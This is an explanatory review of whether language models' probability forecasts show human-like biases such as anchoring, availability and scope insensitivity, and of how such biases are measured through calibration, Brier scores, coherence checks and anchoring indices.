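# Can Language Models Detect and Correct Bias in Their Own Risk Forecasts?

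## What makes a forecast biased, and how can bias be measured?

Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, will give a probability for almost any future event, and people increasingly ask them for forecasts of recessions, floods, epidemics and wars. A forecast is a stated probability that a defined event will happen by a defined date. Psychologists have known since the 1970s that human judgments of probability err in predictable directions. Models learn from human writing, which raises the questions of whether their forecasts err in similar ways, whether a model can notice these errors, and whether noticing them improves the forecast.

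Suppose someone asks a model how likely a certain share is to fall sharply tomorrow, and the model answers 15%. The person asks again in a new session, adding "My phone battery is at 70%, by the way," and the model answers 22%. These percentages are invented, but Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, added that same sentence to questions about next-day stock returns. They found that the model's probabilities then contradicted one another more than they had without it.

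A phone battery has no bearing on a share price, so both answers rest on the same evidence, and at most one of them can be the right probability given that evidence. *CONTESTS* (2024), a framework for comparing the probabilities a model gives to one expression under different methods, relies on the same reasoning. If the methods disagree, at least one of them is miscalibrated, and both could be. Most people ask only once, so they see either 15% or 22% and can't tell from the answer that a stray remark could have changed it.

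### How a model arrives at a number

Developers first train a language model on a very large body of text to predict what comes next. Given a prompt, the model computes a probability for every possible next fragment of text, selects one, appends it and repeats. It produces a forecast of "15%" the same way as any other phrase, so the figure is not a direct readout of the model's internal probabilities, which apply to fragments of text rather than share prices. Everything in the prompt, including the battery, enters the computation, and nothing in the design guarantees that irrelevant words have no effect.

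Post-training follows this initial stage and shapes how the model answers people. Developers reward answers that human raters or automatic graders prefer, so that the model follows instructions and responds in a certain manner. Many current models also write a reasoning trace, which is the text they produce while working toward an answer. A trace might mention a base rate (how often events of the same kind have happened in the past) and then adjust it for recent news. The trace can influence the final number, but it may not mention everything else that did. Andrews and Sarkar note that they measure a property of a model's responses, which may or may not correspond to "beliefs" in any meaningful sense.

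### Scoring a forecast

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about one in ten of the events they give a 10% chance should happen. In *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), Tversky and Kahneman found that people could be overconfident or too cautious about the same quantities, depending on how they were asked. One group considered 24 unknown quantities, such as the air distance from New Delhi to Peking, and gave values that they thought the truth had only a 10% chance of falling beyond. The truth fell beyond those values 24% of the time, so this group was overconfident. A second group saw the first group's typical values and judged the odds that the truth fell beyond them. This group was too cautious, giving an average probability of 34% to events that happened 26% of the time.

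The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the mean squared gap between forecast probabilities and outcomes coded 0 or 1. Lower scores are better. If a model gives four events probabilities of 0.9, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1, and only the first happens, the gaps are 0.1, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1. Their squares are 0.01, 0.36, 0.04 and 0.01, which average 0.105. A model that gives every event a probability of 0.5 always scores 0.25.

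Good calibration does not guarantee a good score. If it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says 30% every morning is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts are useless for deciding when to carry an umbrella. Their Brier score is 0.21, where 0 is perfect.

### Bias and noise

A model may give different answers when asked the same question five times, because it usually selects each text fragment partly by chance. This variation is noise. Bias is error in a consistent direction, which averaging repeated answers does not remove.

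The two add up in a simple way. Let q be the true probability of the event given the available evidence, p the answer on a single run, and m the average answer over many runs. The error p − q splits into (p − m) + (m − q). Square it and take the average over runs. The cross term vanishes, because p − m averages to zero, and what remains is

E[(p − q)²] = (m − q)² + Var(p).

Expected squared error equals bias squared plus variance. Suppose the true probability is 0.10 and five answers are 0.18, 0.20, 0.20, 0.20 and 0.22. The average is 0.20, so the bias is 0.10 and its square is 0.01. The variance is 0.00016, less than 2% of the total. Averaging enough answers could remove almost all of the variance, but the forecast would still be about twice the true probability.

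A similarly lopsided split can occur in practice. Andrews and Sarkar asked GPT-OSS-120B, an openly released OpenAI model, each question five times, and 95% of the answers were identical on all five runs. Identical answers can still be wrong. Averaging the runs made the probabilities only modestly more consistent with one another because there was so little variation to remove.

### Three ways to look for bias

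Comparing forecasts with outcomes is the only direct way to measure accuracy, but waiting for outcomes is slow, and the questions that matter most for planning are often years from being settled. Researchers can instead backtest, which means asking the model about events that have already happened, but the model may have read the answers during training. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) point out in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* that it is often unclear what a model's training data contain, and that some kinds of question have almost no suitable past cases, as was true of pandemics before 2020.

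Bias is much harder to measure when events are rare. Suppose 100 independent risks each have a true probability of 1% this year, and a model forecasts 2% for every one, twice the true risk. There is a 37% chance that none of the events happens. If the model's forecasts were correct, that chance would still be 13%, so a year with no events is only weak evidence that the forecasts are too high. The model's expected Brier score is 0.0100, almost the same as the 0.0099 expected for a forecaster who gives the true probabilities.

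Coherence checks can be run before the outcome is known, because they test only whether several forecasts obey the rules of probability. A model that gives each of two rival parties a 60% chance of winning the same election fails such a check, because the two chances add up to more than 100%. Paleka and colleagues use ten such rules. For example, the probabilities of an event and its opposite must sum to one, and two wordings of the same question must get the same answer. If one event implies another, it cannot be more likely than the other. The probability that A and B both happen must equal the probability of A times the probability of B given A.

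Andrews and Sarkar measure incoherence as the guaranteed profit available to someone who bets against the model at odds set by its own probabilities. The statistician Bruno de Finetti proved that a set of probabilities is coherent exactly when no combination of bets guarantees a profit. A combination that does is called a Dutch book. In one case from their data, a model assigned a probability of 0.4000 to a share's return falling in one range, 0.3833 to the range next to it, and 0.8167 to the two ranges combined, although the two parts sum to only 0.7833. A bettor who buys a third of a unit on each part and sells a third of a unit on the whole gains about 1.1 cents per dollar staked, whatever the return.

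Coherent forecasts can still be badly wrong. Andrews and Sarkar imagine a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150%, a set of forecasts that is perfectly coherent. Tversky and Kahneman made the same point in 1974 with a gambler who believes that tails becomes more likely after a run of heads. His probabilities for sequences of tosses can be internally consistent, yet they conflict with the fact that each toss is independent of the others.

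Coherence is still some evidence of accuracy. Among the 15 models that Andrews and Sarkar tested, the more coherent ones tended to have better Brier scores, with a rank correlation of 0.91. But incoherence varied about a hundredfold between models, while Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216, so a large improvement in coherence may come with only a small improvement in accuracy.

A researcher can also change one irrelevant feature of the prompt and see whether the answer changes. Andrews and Sarkar tried seven short notes from the person asking. These included the phone battery, a morning coffee, fear about the stock, optimism, having 10% of one's savings in the company, and a gut feeling that the probability was around 70%. Most of the notes made GPT-OSS-120B significantly less coherent, in some cases by a factor of about ten. The gut feeling and the optimism reduced coherence the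 most, though those two, unlike the coffee, might conceivably carry some information about the stock.

An irrelevant number could make forecasts incoherent. If seeing 70% shifts every answer toward 70%, the forecast for an event might rise from 15% to 22%, while the forecast for its opposite falls only from 85% to 83%. The two would then sum to 105% instead of 100%.

Experiments of this kind give strong evidence of influence because only one part of the prompt changes. They do not show which answer is right, and they detect only the influences that researchers think to test. If a model estimates every risk at twice its true value, with or without the remark about the battery, the two answers will match and the experiment will not detect the error.

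### Anchoring, availability and scope insensitivity

Psychologists used the same method on people long before language models existed. For their 1974 paper, Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of their subjects, then asked them whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries was above or below the number on the wheel, and what the percentage was. The median estimate was 25% among subjects who saw the wheel stop at 10 and 45% among those who saw it stop at 65. This pull of an estimate toward a number seen beforehand, even an irrelevant one, is called anchoring. Paying subjects for accuracy did not reduce it.

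An anchor can also be a number that people work out themselves. Tversky and Kahneman gave high school students five seconds to estimate 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, and the median answer was 2,250. The median was only 512 when the same product was written in ascending order. The correct answer is 40,320. The students apparently worked out the first few steps and adjusted too little from there.

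A system with many parts, such as a reactor, fails if any one of its essential components fails, so the overall risk can be high even when each component is very reliable. People who start from the small risk of a single component tend to adjust it too little, and so underestimate the risk to the whole system. They also tend to overestimate the chance that a plan will succeed when it needs every step to work, because each step on its own looks likely.

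Availability means judging an event more likely because examples of it come easily to mind. In *Availability* (1973), Tversky and Kahneman played people recorded lists of 39 names. Some lists had 19 very famous women and 20 less famous men; in others the sexes were reversed. Of the 99 people asked whether the list held more men or more women, 80 wrongly chose the sex with the famous names. A separate group, asked to recall the names, remembered on average 12.3 of the 19 famous ones and 8.4 of the 20 others. In another study, 105 of 152 people thought that most of five consonants, including K and R, appear more often as the first letter of a word than as the third. All five are more common as the third letter, but it is far easier to think of words by their first. Because the true counts were known, these experiments established the direction of the error as well as its existence, which the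 wheel of fortune experiment alone does not do.

Ease of recall is usually a decent guide to frequency, because common things come to mind more readily. It fails when something other than frequency makes examples memorable, such as fame, recency or vividness. Tversky and Kahneman suggest that seeing a house burn probably raises a person's estimate of the risk of fire more than reading about a fire in the local paper does.

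Scope insensitivity means giving nearly the same answer when the number affected, the threshold or the time span changes greatly. *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation* (Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues, 1992) reports the best-known demonstration. Exxon had hired the researchers after the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill to examine surveys that put a money value on environmental harm. They asked shoppers in two Georgia malls what their households would pay for nets over waste-oil ponds, where migrating birds were dying. Each person read one of three versions, in which the nets would save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds a year. The average answers were $80, $78 and $88, so a hundredfold increase in birds raised the average by a tenth. The median was $25 in all three groups.

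This well-known result is open to some doubt. Carson (1997), in *Contingent Valuation Surveys and Tests of Insensitivity to Scope*, notes that the survey also described the three quantities as "much less than 1%", "less than 1%" and "about 2%" of the bird population, so anyone who attended to the percentages would have seen three small numbers. After trimming the extreme answers, Carson found a statistically significant rise in the answers with the percentage saved, though the averages did not rise steadily. He conceded that the study should probably count as evidence of insensitivity, but he drew on more than 30 other tests to argue that careful survey design can generally avoid the problem. Lopes and Kipperberg (2020), in *Diagnosing Insensitivity to Scope in Contingent Valuation*, asked about oil spills of four sizes in Arctic Norway, and their baseline analysis was ambiguous.

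Payments for birds are also not forecasts, so the analogy is imperfect. An epidemic that kills at least a million people also kills at least a thousand, so the probability of at least a million deaths cannot exceed the probability of at least a thousand. But the rules of probability do not determine how far apart the two should be. Giving both the same probability is coherent but very unlikely to be accurate, and only outside evidence about how epidemics vary in size can show how much they should differ.

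### The bias blind spot

People who know about these biases tend to see them more in others than in themselves. Pronin, Lin and Ross, in *The Bias Blind Spot* (2002), described eight biases to 24 Stanford students and asked how strongly each applied to them and to the average American, on a scale from 1 to 9. The students' mean rating was 5.31 for themselves and 6.75 for the average American. Later surveys found the same pattern when students compared themselves with their classmates and when airport travelers compared themselves with other travelers.

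In another study, 91 students compared themselves with their fellow students on traits such as dependability and selfishness, and 79 rated themselves better than average. They then read that 70 to 80% of people overrate themselves in this way, and were asked how accurate their own ratings had been. Only 19 of the 79 accepted that they had rated themselves too highly. The other 60 said their ratings were accurate or too modest. Some of those 60 were no doubt right, but they could not all be, because only about half of the 91 can be above the median.

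Pronin (2007), in *Perception and misperception of bias in human judgment*, attributes the blind spot partly to people's trust in introspection. They look inward for signs of bias, find none and conclude that they were objective, although bias tends to work without people noticing it. The 2002 surveys fit this account. People did not claim to be less prone than others to procrastinate or to underestimate how long a task will take, failings that become obvious once the deadline has passed.

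Errors in probability estimates rarely become obvious. Tversky and Kahneman observed in 1974 that a person could discover poor calibration by tallying how often events they gave the same probability came true, but that people don't naturally group events this way. Without a tally, someone may never notice that only half of the things they were 90% sure of happened.

### Detecting a bias and correcting it

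"Dealing with bias" can mean detecting that a bias exists and affects a given forecast, estimating its size and direction, or correcting it to produce a forecast that is closer to the truth. A model that succeeds at one of these may still fail at the next.

In the share price example, comparing the 15% and 22% forecasts reveals an influence but not the error in either number. If the true probability is 25%, the remark about the battery improved the forecast, and removing its effect would make the forecast worse. Knowing the direction of the bias isn't enough to correct it either. Suppose the true probability is 10%, and a model that answered 15% is told that an anchor raised its answer. If it then drops to 2%, it has moved in the right direction for the right reason, but its error has grown from five percentage points to eight.

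Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that generated questions logically related to the original one, found contradictions among a model's answers, and adjusted the probabilities to remove them. The adjusted forecasts did better on the coherence rules the procedure targeted. They did not reliably do better on other coherence rules, and they were no more accurate about what happened.

Bias can also be corrected without the model detecting it. If a model's past 20% forecasts came true 10% of the time, a person or a simple formula can lower the next one, even if the model labels that forecast unbiased when asked.

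## Do models anchor on numbers in the prompt?

Language models do anchor on numbers in the prompt, though the effect ranges from almost nothing to nearly copying the number. In a question about the risk of a recession, that number might be a bank's forecast, last year's figure or the user's own guess. Researchers have tested dozens of models with versions of Tversky and Kahneman's experiment, in which a number from a wheel of fortune shifted people's estimates even though it had no connection to the question. Most of these tests used factual questions rather than forecasts.

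### The anchoring index

To compare experiments, researchers ask a question once with a high anchor and once with a low one. The anchoring index is the change in the estimate divided by the change in the anchor:

index = (estimate with high anchor − estimate with low anchor) / (high anchor − low anchor).

If a model forecasts 18% after seeing the number 10%, and 24% after seeing 40%, the forecasts differ by 6 points and the anchors by 30, so the anchoring index is 6/30, or 0.2. An index of 0 means the anchor made no difference, and 1 means the estimate moved as far as the anchor did. The wheel of fortune experiment gives (45 − 25)/(65 − 10), or 0.36. Human results are usually around 0.4 to 0.6, according to *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (Huang, Bie and colleagues, 2025).

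Populations and prices can differ by factors of thousands, so ratios are more useful for them than differences. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, uses logarithms:

log index = [ln(estimate with high anchor) − ln(estimate with low anchor)] / [ln(high anchor) − ln(low anchor)].

If the anchors are 1,500 and 667 and the answers are 1,100 and 900, the log index is about 0.25.

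The plain index can badly understate the effect on a forecast of a rare event. Suppose anchors of 10% and 40% produce forecasts of 1% and 2%. The index is only 0.03, even though the forecast risk has doubled. Calculating the index in log odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), suits this case better and gives 0.39.

The index also depends on which anchors the experimenter chooses, so small differences between studies don't mean much. If anchors of 10% and 90% had produced the same forecasts of 18% and 24%, the index would have been 0.075 instead of 0.2.

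### Fjords, pelicans and slot machines

Huang and colleagues built SynAnchors, a set of 100 questions that the model DeepSeek-R1 drafted and human annotators checked. Sixty of the questions follow the two steps of the wheel of fortune experiment. For example, the researchers first asked a model whether Norway has more or fewer than 2,500 fjords, and then asked for its own estimate. They asked each question 100 times with each anchor and calculated the index from the median answers.

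In the other 40 questions, an unrelated statement comes first, such as "The slot machine stopped on 114", and then a question such as how much a pelican weighs. Here the researchers measured how far the answer moved, as a percentage of the answer without the statement. They counted a question as anchored if the difference was statistically significant and also large, meaning an index above 0.4 or an average change above 20%. These are the results for seven of their eleven models:

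| Model | Index, higher-or-lower questions | Average change, stray-number questions | Share of all questions anchored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.62 | 62% | 57% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.61 | 23% | 51% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.39 | 27% | 35% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.48 | 16% | 37% |
| GPT-4o | 0.34 | 11% | 27% |
| Qwen3-235B (thinking mode) | 0.32 | 8% | 22% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.28 | 11% | 25% |

The first two columns probably overstate anchoring. Huang and colleagues took the absolute value of each index, so an answer that moved away from the anchor counts the same as one that moved toward it. Noise also inflates the second column, because two answers to the pelican question would often differ even without the slot machine. Noise affects the last column less, because a difference must be significant to count.

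The more capable models mostly ignored the slot machine number. Qwen3-235B was anchored on 33% of the higher-or-lower questions but only 5% of the stray-number ones. For GPT-4o, the rates were 37% and 13%. Huang and colleagues suggest that models connect an irrelevant number less strongly with the question. The number in a higher-or-lower question may also look like a hint, because people who ask whether there are more than 2,500 fjords usually have some reason to pick 2,500.

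Owusu and Feldman (2026), in *Anchoring Depends on Confidence and Post-Training in Language Models*, studied what makes a model less susceptible to an irrelevant number in its prompt. They gave six open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) 50 factual questions from earlier experiments on people. One was how old Mahatma Gandhi was when he died, preceded by a remark that a slot machine had stopped on 64 or on 79. The researchers calculated the probability that each model assigned to nine candidate answers, with and without the remark, rather than having the model write an answer. They then measured how much probability moved between candidates. For example, if the probability of "78" falls from 0.50 to 0.40 and that of "79" rises from 0.10 to 0.20, the shift is 0.10.

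Models that put most of their probability on one candidate before seeing the anchor moved less. A one-standard-deviation increase in this certainty was associated with a shift about 0.04 smaller. Accuracy made no detectable difference once the researchers controlled for certainty, so confidently wrong models resisted the anchor about as well as confidently right ones. The main findings held when the researchers extended the test to 99 questions.

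A forecast that doesn't change when someone mentions a stray number may therefore still be wrong. Certainty in this experiment means certainty about which number to write, not certainty that an event will happen. A model can be very sure that "15%" is the answer. GPT-OSS-120B showed something like this certainty about uncertain events when it gave Andrews and Sarkar identical answers on all five runs for most questions.

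High anchors had more effect than low ones. In the models with ordinary instruction training, high anchors moved the estimate toward the anchor on 78 to 86% of questions, but low anchors did so on only 50 to 64%, not much better than chance. So much of the measured change in these models' estimates after a low anchor had no consistent direction.

### Numbers that carry information

Moving toward a number is only a mistake if the number deserves less weight than the model gives it. Suppose a model's own estimate has an error variance of s², a source's figure has an error variance of t², and the two errors are independent. The most accurate weighted average of the two gives the source's figure a weight of

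w = s² / (s² + t²).

If the source's figure rises by one unit, the estimate should rise by w, so w is the correct anchoring index. This index is zero for a random number and 0.8 for a source whose typical error is half the model's. In the second case, a model with an index of 0.2 would be giving the source far too little weight.

Jhang's Experiment A tests how much a model's response to an anchor depends on the anchor's stated source. It uses 50 factual questions, 30 of them from SynAnchors, with anchors set at 1.5 times the true value and at the true value divided by 1.5. One version of the prompt attributes the number to an unrelated random-number generator and asks whether the true value is higher or lower. The other attributes the same number to a "reliable reference source". The difference between the two versions' log indices measures the effect of the stated source.

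With the random number, Qwen3-8B, a small open model that Jhang ran without reasoning, had a log index of about 0.95. Its answers were about 2.15 times as high after the high anchor as after the low one, and copying both anchors would have given a ratio of 2.25. GPT-OSS-120B had an index of 0.04, meaning its answers were about 3% higher after the high anchor. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 also had small average indices. The effect was not statistically distinguishable from zero in Sonnet 5.5 or GPT-OSS-120B, though this doesn't establish that it was zero.

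These are the most current results on irrelevant anchors, and they are encouraging, but the questions may have been too easy. Jhang left GPT-6.1 Sol and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash out of the formal anchoring tests because preliminary tests showed they could already answer too many of the questions. A model can recall a mountain's height without using either anchor, but it has to estimate next year's inflation rate, so random numbers might still affect its forecasts even if they don't affect its answers to these questions.

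The version with the reliable source can't be scored by accuracy, because both of its numbers are wrong by a factor of 1.5, so a model that reasonably trusts the source gives a worse answer than one that ignores it. AnchorBench, a set of tests that Borjigin and colleagues presented in 2026, also separates plausible anchors from irrelevant ones. Jhang describes it as the work closest to Experiment A.

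Market prices and expert estimates are the hard case because they contain information, but it is unclear how much. Suppose a user writes that a prediction market gives an event a 40% chance, and the model moves from 20% to 35%. That could be right if many people trade in the market, but wrong if the price is a week old or reflects a handful of small bets. The market's errors and the model's are also probably correlated, since traders and models read much of the same news. In the example where the source's typical error is half the model's, a correlation of 0.5 between the errors raises the correct index from 0.8 to 1. The model should then adopt the price, so even an index of 1 does not prove bias.

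When a prompt attributes a figure to an expert, the model must also judge whether the description of the expert is true. *Confirmation Bias in LLM Pricing Recommendations* (2026) separates the influence of a suggested price from the credibility added by the authority of whoever suggested it. A user who writes "our consultant thinks 40%" supplies both a number and a reason to trust it, and the model usually can't check either.

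Lou and Sun (2024), in *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models*, gave models hints in the form of facts and expert opinions, and found that anchoring was common. Some of the response to the experts is probably reasonable deference, since a model that doesn't know an answer should listen to someone described as an expert, even if the experimenter made the figure up. It is more worrying that telling the models to ignore the figures did not remove their effect, because a user who learns that an expert's number was a typing error will want the model to disregard it.

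### What happens inside the model

Written answers can hide small effects, because a model may still write "15%" after the probability of that answer has fallen from 0.9 to 0.6. Owusu and Feldman calculated the probabilities directly, which reveals the shift and removes the noise from random sampling. But this method limits the model to the researchers' candidate answers and doesn't let it write out any reasoning.

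*Anchors in the Machine* (Valencia-Clavijo, 2025) applies this approach to Tversky and Kahneman's question about African countries in the United Nations, with its original anchors of 10 and 65. Because that experiment may well be in a model's training data, the study also uses less familiar pairs, such as 15 and 70, and questions about other groups of countries. It then divides the prompt into fields and calculates a Banzhaf value for each one, a measure from game theory of the average change in the output when that field is added, taken over every combination of the other fields. This can show that the anchor, rather than the wording around it, caused a shift, but not how the model uses the number.

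Huang and colleagues ran Llama-3.1-8B on intact and corrupted prompts for ten questions on which the model was known to anchor. In the corrupted run, they restored the model's internal states one at a time to see which ones brought back the original answer. The states at the anchor and at the words "higher" and "lower" affected the answer only before the middle of the model's 32 layers, and their effect was no larger than that of the states at the subject of the question. They concluded that anchoring is shallow, and they hope that more reasoning can reduce it.

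That conclusion goes somewhat beyond the evidence. As a model processes a prompt, information moves from each word's position toward the end of the text, where the model produces its answer. The state at the anchor's position might stop mattering after the early layers because the anchor's influence has already spread to other positions. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) uses a more suitable method, which ranks the connections between a model's components as well as the components themselves.

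Researchers need access to a model's internals for this kind of work, which rules out most leading commercial systems. Small open models are convenient to study, but Jhang's results suggest they are poor substitutes when the subject is anchoring. On the same questions, Qwen3-8B nearly copied the random number, while GPT-OSS-120B nearly ignored it. A mechanism found in a model like Qwen3-8B may hardly operate in one like GPT-OSS-120B, or later computation may cancel its effect.

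### Do stronger models anchor less?

Huang and colleagues found more anchoring in small models than in large ones, and the least in their two reasoning models, which write out their reasoning at length before answering. Jhang cites a study of simulated price negotiations in which reasoning models were also less prone to anchoring. The low indices of GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 fit this pattern.

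Lou and Sun found anchoring even in the stronger GPT models, and asking them to reason step by step did not get rid of it. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) tested eight models as graders and found that seven gave lower scores when the prompt included an earlier score and its accompanying details. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the largest shift in absolute terms, about 0.7 of a point, while the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B showed no clear shift. However, the prompts added details as well as a number, so the number alone may not explain the shifts. An earlier score may also give a grader useful information, so being influenced by it is not necessarily a bias.

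*Anchoring Bias in Generative AI* compared five models on a pricing problem. GPT-4o had an anchoring index of 13%, and GPT-4.5 had one of about 6%. The other three models' answers did not change with the anchor, and the researchers concluded that anchoring depends on the model.

Much of this disagreement could come from differences in the kind of number used as an anchor. The evidence that stronger models resist anchoring is best for plainly irrelevant numbers. The contrary results mostly involve numbers that might be informative, such as an expert's estimate or an earlier grade, and a stronger model may be better at recognizing when a number is relevant. Larger models' greater factual knowledge is another likely explanation, because Owusu and Feldman's results suggest that models resist anchors when they are already confident in an answer. Huang and colleagues tried to choose questions that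 models could not already answer, but Jhang's screening suggests that current models can answer many of them.

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of reasoning, because DeepSeek-R1 differs from GPT-4o in many ways besides its reasoning trace. A cleaner test would change only the amount of reasoning within a single model. A random number in the prompt probably has little effect on how the best current models answer factual questions. It is much less clear whether they resist anchoring as well when nobody knows the answer.

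### From factual questions to forecasts

Most of this evidence comes from questions about facts that anyone could look up. SynAnchors consists mainly of factual quantities, with some subjective questions, and Owusu and Feldman, Valencia-Clavijo, and Jhang's Experiment A all use factual quantities. Lou and Sun's experiments date from 2024, so the models they tested are now several generations old.

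Andrews and Sarkar's share price questions come closer to risk forecasting, and one of their notes mentioned a gut feeling of around 70%. But they measured incoherence rather than how far each forecast moved toward 70%.

In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024) had models estimate a quantity on an 11-point percentage scale, either directly or after first comparing it with an anchor. The scale's ten-point steps are too coarse for rare events. If an anchor doubled a forecast from 1% to 2%, the model's answer would not change.

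## Do models overrate vivid risks and neglect scale?

A story can shift a forecast, just as a number can. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* tests 20 models for this effect, called availability. Malberg and colleagues had GPT-4o generate 1,000 test cases from 200 management scenarios, such as a drug company manager deciding whether to begin Phase 3 trials. Each model estimated the probability of an outcome twice, once with no example and once after reading about a recent case where it happened.

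The score for each case is the difference between the two answers divided by the larger one, so a ten-point move scores 0.125 from 70% to 80% but 0.5 from 10% to 20%. GPT-4o averaged 0.13. Availability is listed seventeenth of the 30 biases, which are ordered roughly from the strongest average to the weakest, and is well below anchoring, which averaged 0.39. So in 2024 the effect was real in at least some models, but fairly mild.

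In *CogBias*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reran cases from this collection on three models of about the same age. The added material shifted answers by 2.7 to 7.7 percentage points on average. Those averages pool several biases, so they only roughly indicate the size of any one.

It is also unclear how much of the movement is a mistake, because a recent example can be evidence. Suppose an outcome occurred in 2 of the 10 past cases a forecaster knows about. If one more case turns up and the outcome occurred there too, the forecast should rise from 20% to about 27%, or 3 in 11. But an example that someone sought out to make a point should hardly move the forecast, because a determined person can find an example of almost anything. The test measures how strongly a model responds to an example, but the right response depends on how someone chose the example, so the test is weak evidence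 that availability makes forecasts worse.

### What the training text covers too heavily

Models can also encounter vivid examples in their training text, before anyone writes a prompt. People rarely write about ordinary events, because everyone already knows about them. As *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) explains, this leaves likely events underrepresented in text and unlikely ones overrepresented. *Visual Commonsense in Pretrained Unimodal and Multimodal Models* (2022) gives the example of plane crashes, which take up far more news text than motorcycle crashes, even though motorcycle crashes may be more common.

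An invented example shows how large the distortion could be. Suppose road crashes kill 1,000 people in a year and plane crashes kill 10, and newspapers print two stories for each road death and 300 for each plane death. That makes 2,000 stories about roads and 3,000 about planes. A system that judged frequency by counting stories would attribute 60% of these deaths to planes, when the true share is about 1%.

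Language models don't have to repeat the emphasis of news coverage, because their training text also includes textbooks and mortality tables, and a single table can supply the death rates that thousands of news stories obscure. In *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022) asked models for the typical colors of objects, which writers rarely mention. Earlier work had found that smaller models such as GPT-2 exaggerated the slant of their training text, but very large models such as GPT-3 and PaLM seemed to overcome some of it. This result may not carry over to risks, since newspapers have more commercial reason to report unusual dangers than unusual colors.

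*Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (2025) found that the probabilities language models assign to text do not reliably separate impossible events from merely improbable ones. A leading model's written forecast of "2%" could still be sound, because the study measured text probabilities rather than written forecasts, and many of the models were small. But the result does show that the probabilities underlying such a forecast may be poor for very unlikely events, which include most disasters.

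Researchers could test whether models overrate vivid risks by asking them how many people die each year from a list of causes, then comparing the answers with official statistics. If models had an availability bias, their errors would follow the amount of media coverage each cause receives. Tests of this kind seem to be scarce. *Hollywood's misrepresentation of death* (2024) makes a similar comparison for films, using a fan-made catalog of screen deaths and US figures for the ten leading causes of death. It finds that films strongly overrepresent suicide and, to a lesser degree, accidents. The claim that training text leads models to overrate dramatic risks is plausible but mostly untested.

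Some vivid risks, such as existential risk from AI, have no official statistics. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked 241 models to estimate this risk. Their average answer was 10.2%, and the middle 90% of models answered between 3.5% and 15.8%. Human experts disagree far more. The standard deviation also fell from 5.5 percentage points among models released before March 2026 to 3.4 among those released later. In 88% of answers, the main cause was loss of control over AI, which is also the most dramatic scenario.

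None of this shows that 10% is too high. But the models' agreement is weak evidence for that figure, because models trained on the same arguments and surveys can converge on a number whether or not it is right.

### How bad, and how likely

Scope insensitivity can mean that valuations barely change with scale, as with the payments for bird nets, or that probabilities barely change, as when a forecaster gives large and small epidemics nearly the same chance. A model could make either mistake without the other, but only the second matters directly for forecasting.

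The clearest evidence concerns valuations. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (Marks and Vollberg, 2026), ten models rated how good or bad it would feel to win or lose between £0.20 and £12, on a scale from −50 to +50. Marks and Vollberg fitted a curve to the ratings:

rating = β × amount^ρ.

An exponent ρ of 1 means that doubling the amount doubles the rating, while a ρ close to 0 means the amount barely matters. When the nine post-trained models rated each amount in a separate prompt, ρ ranged from 0.01 to 0.37. The largest amount was 60 times the smallest, so these exponents imply a rating between 1.04 and 4.5 times as strong for the largest as for the smallest. The usual estimate for people, inferred from their choices, is about 0.88, which would make the rating 37 times as strong. The same calculation gives about 0.02 for the payments for bird nets, similar to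 the models least sensitive to amount.

The flatness depended heavily on how the researchers asked. When they gave two of the models all the amounts in one list, ρ rose to between 0.87 and 0.98. A model given only one amount has to rate £12 in the abstract, and "very good" is a natural answer, but the list lets it rate £12 relative to £0.20.

The models were rating feelings, not making forecasts, and their ratings did not reliably predict their own choices. Offered a gamble or a sure amount, five of the nine models took the gamble at least 94% of the time when it was worth more on average. So the evidence for flat valuations is strong when models rate one amount of money at a time, but we can infer little from it about the probabilities they would give.

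*Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues, 2026) tested Jev, a specialized model that returns choices and probabilities instead of text. In one task, Jev chose between two equally expensive programs, one that eliminated a risk completely and one that prevented more harm overall. It chose the program that prevented more harm in 99.6% of responses when that option came second, but in only 65.6% when it came first. This seems more like a close choice that the order of the options could change than a consistent neglect of scale.

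### Thresholds, difficulty and deadlines

Metaculus, a forecasting website, tested scale with real forecasts in the third quarter of 2024. It ran a tournament for 55 bots, which are automated forecasters built on language models, and compared the best of them with ten professional forecasters. Some questions came in related sets, such as:

- A: Will the total value of all cryptocurrencies exceed $1.5 trillion on September 29?
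- B: Will it exceed $2 trillion?
- C: Will it be above $1.5 trillion but no more than $2 trillion?

B and C cover every way that A can happen and cannot both be true, so P(B) + P(C) must equal P(A). A forecaster who ignores the threshold will give B nearly the same probability as A, and adding C then makes the sum too high. Metaculus found that the professionals' sum was 1.02 times P(A) on average, and the top bot team's was 1.24 times. At that ratio, if the team gave A a 50% chance, B and C together would get 62%. Most individual bots did considerably worse.

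Neglect of scale is only one possible cause of that excess. The bots also overestimated events in general. When they forecast 29%, the event happened 12% of the time. Suppose the right answers for B and C are 20% and 30%, which makes A 50%, and a bot adds 12 points to everything. It forecasts 32% for B, 42% for C and 62% for A, so B and C add up to 1.19 times P(A), even though the bot responded to the threshold perfectly. The test detects incoherent forecasts, and some of that incoherence is probably scope insensitivity, but we can't tell how much from the ratio alone.

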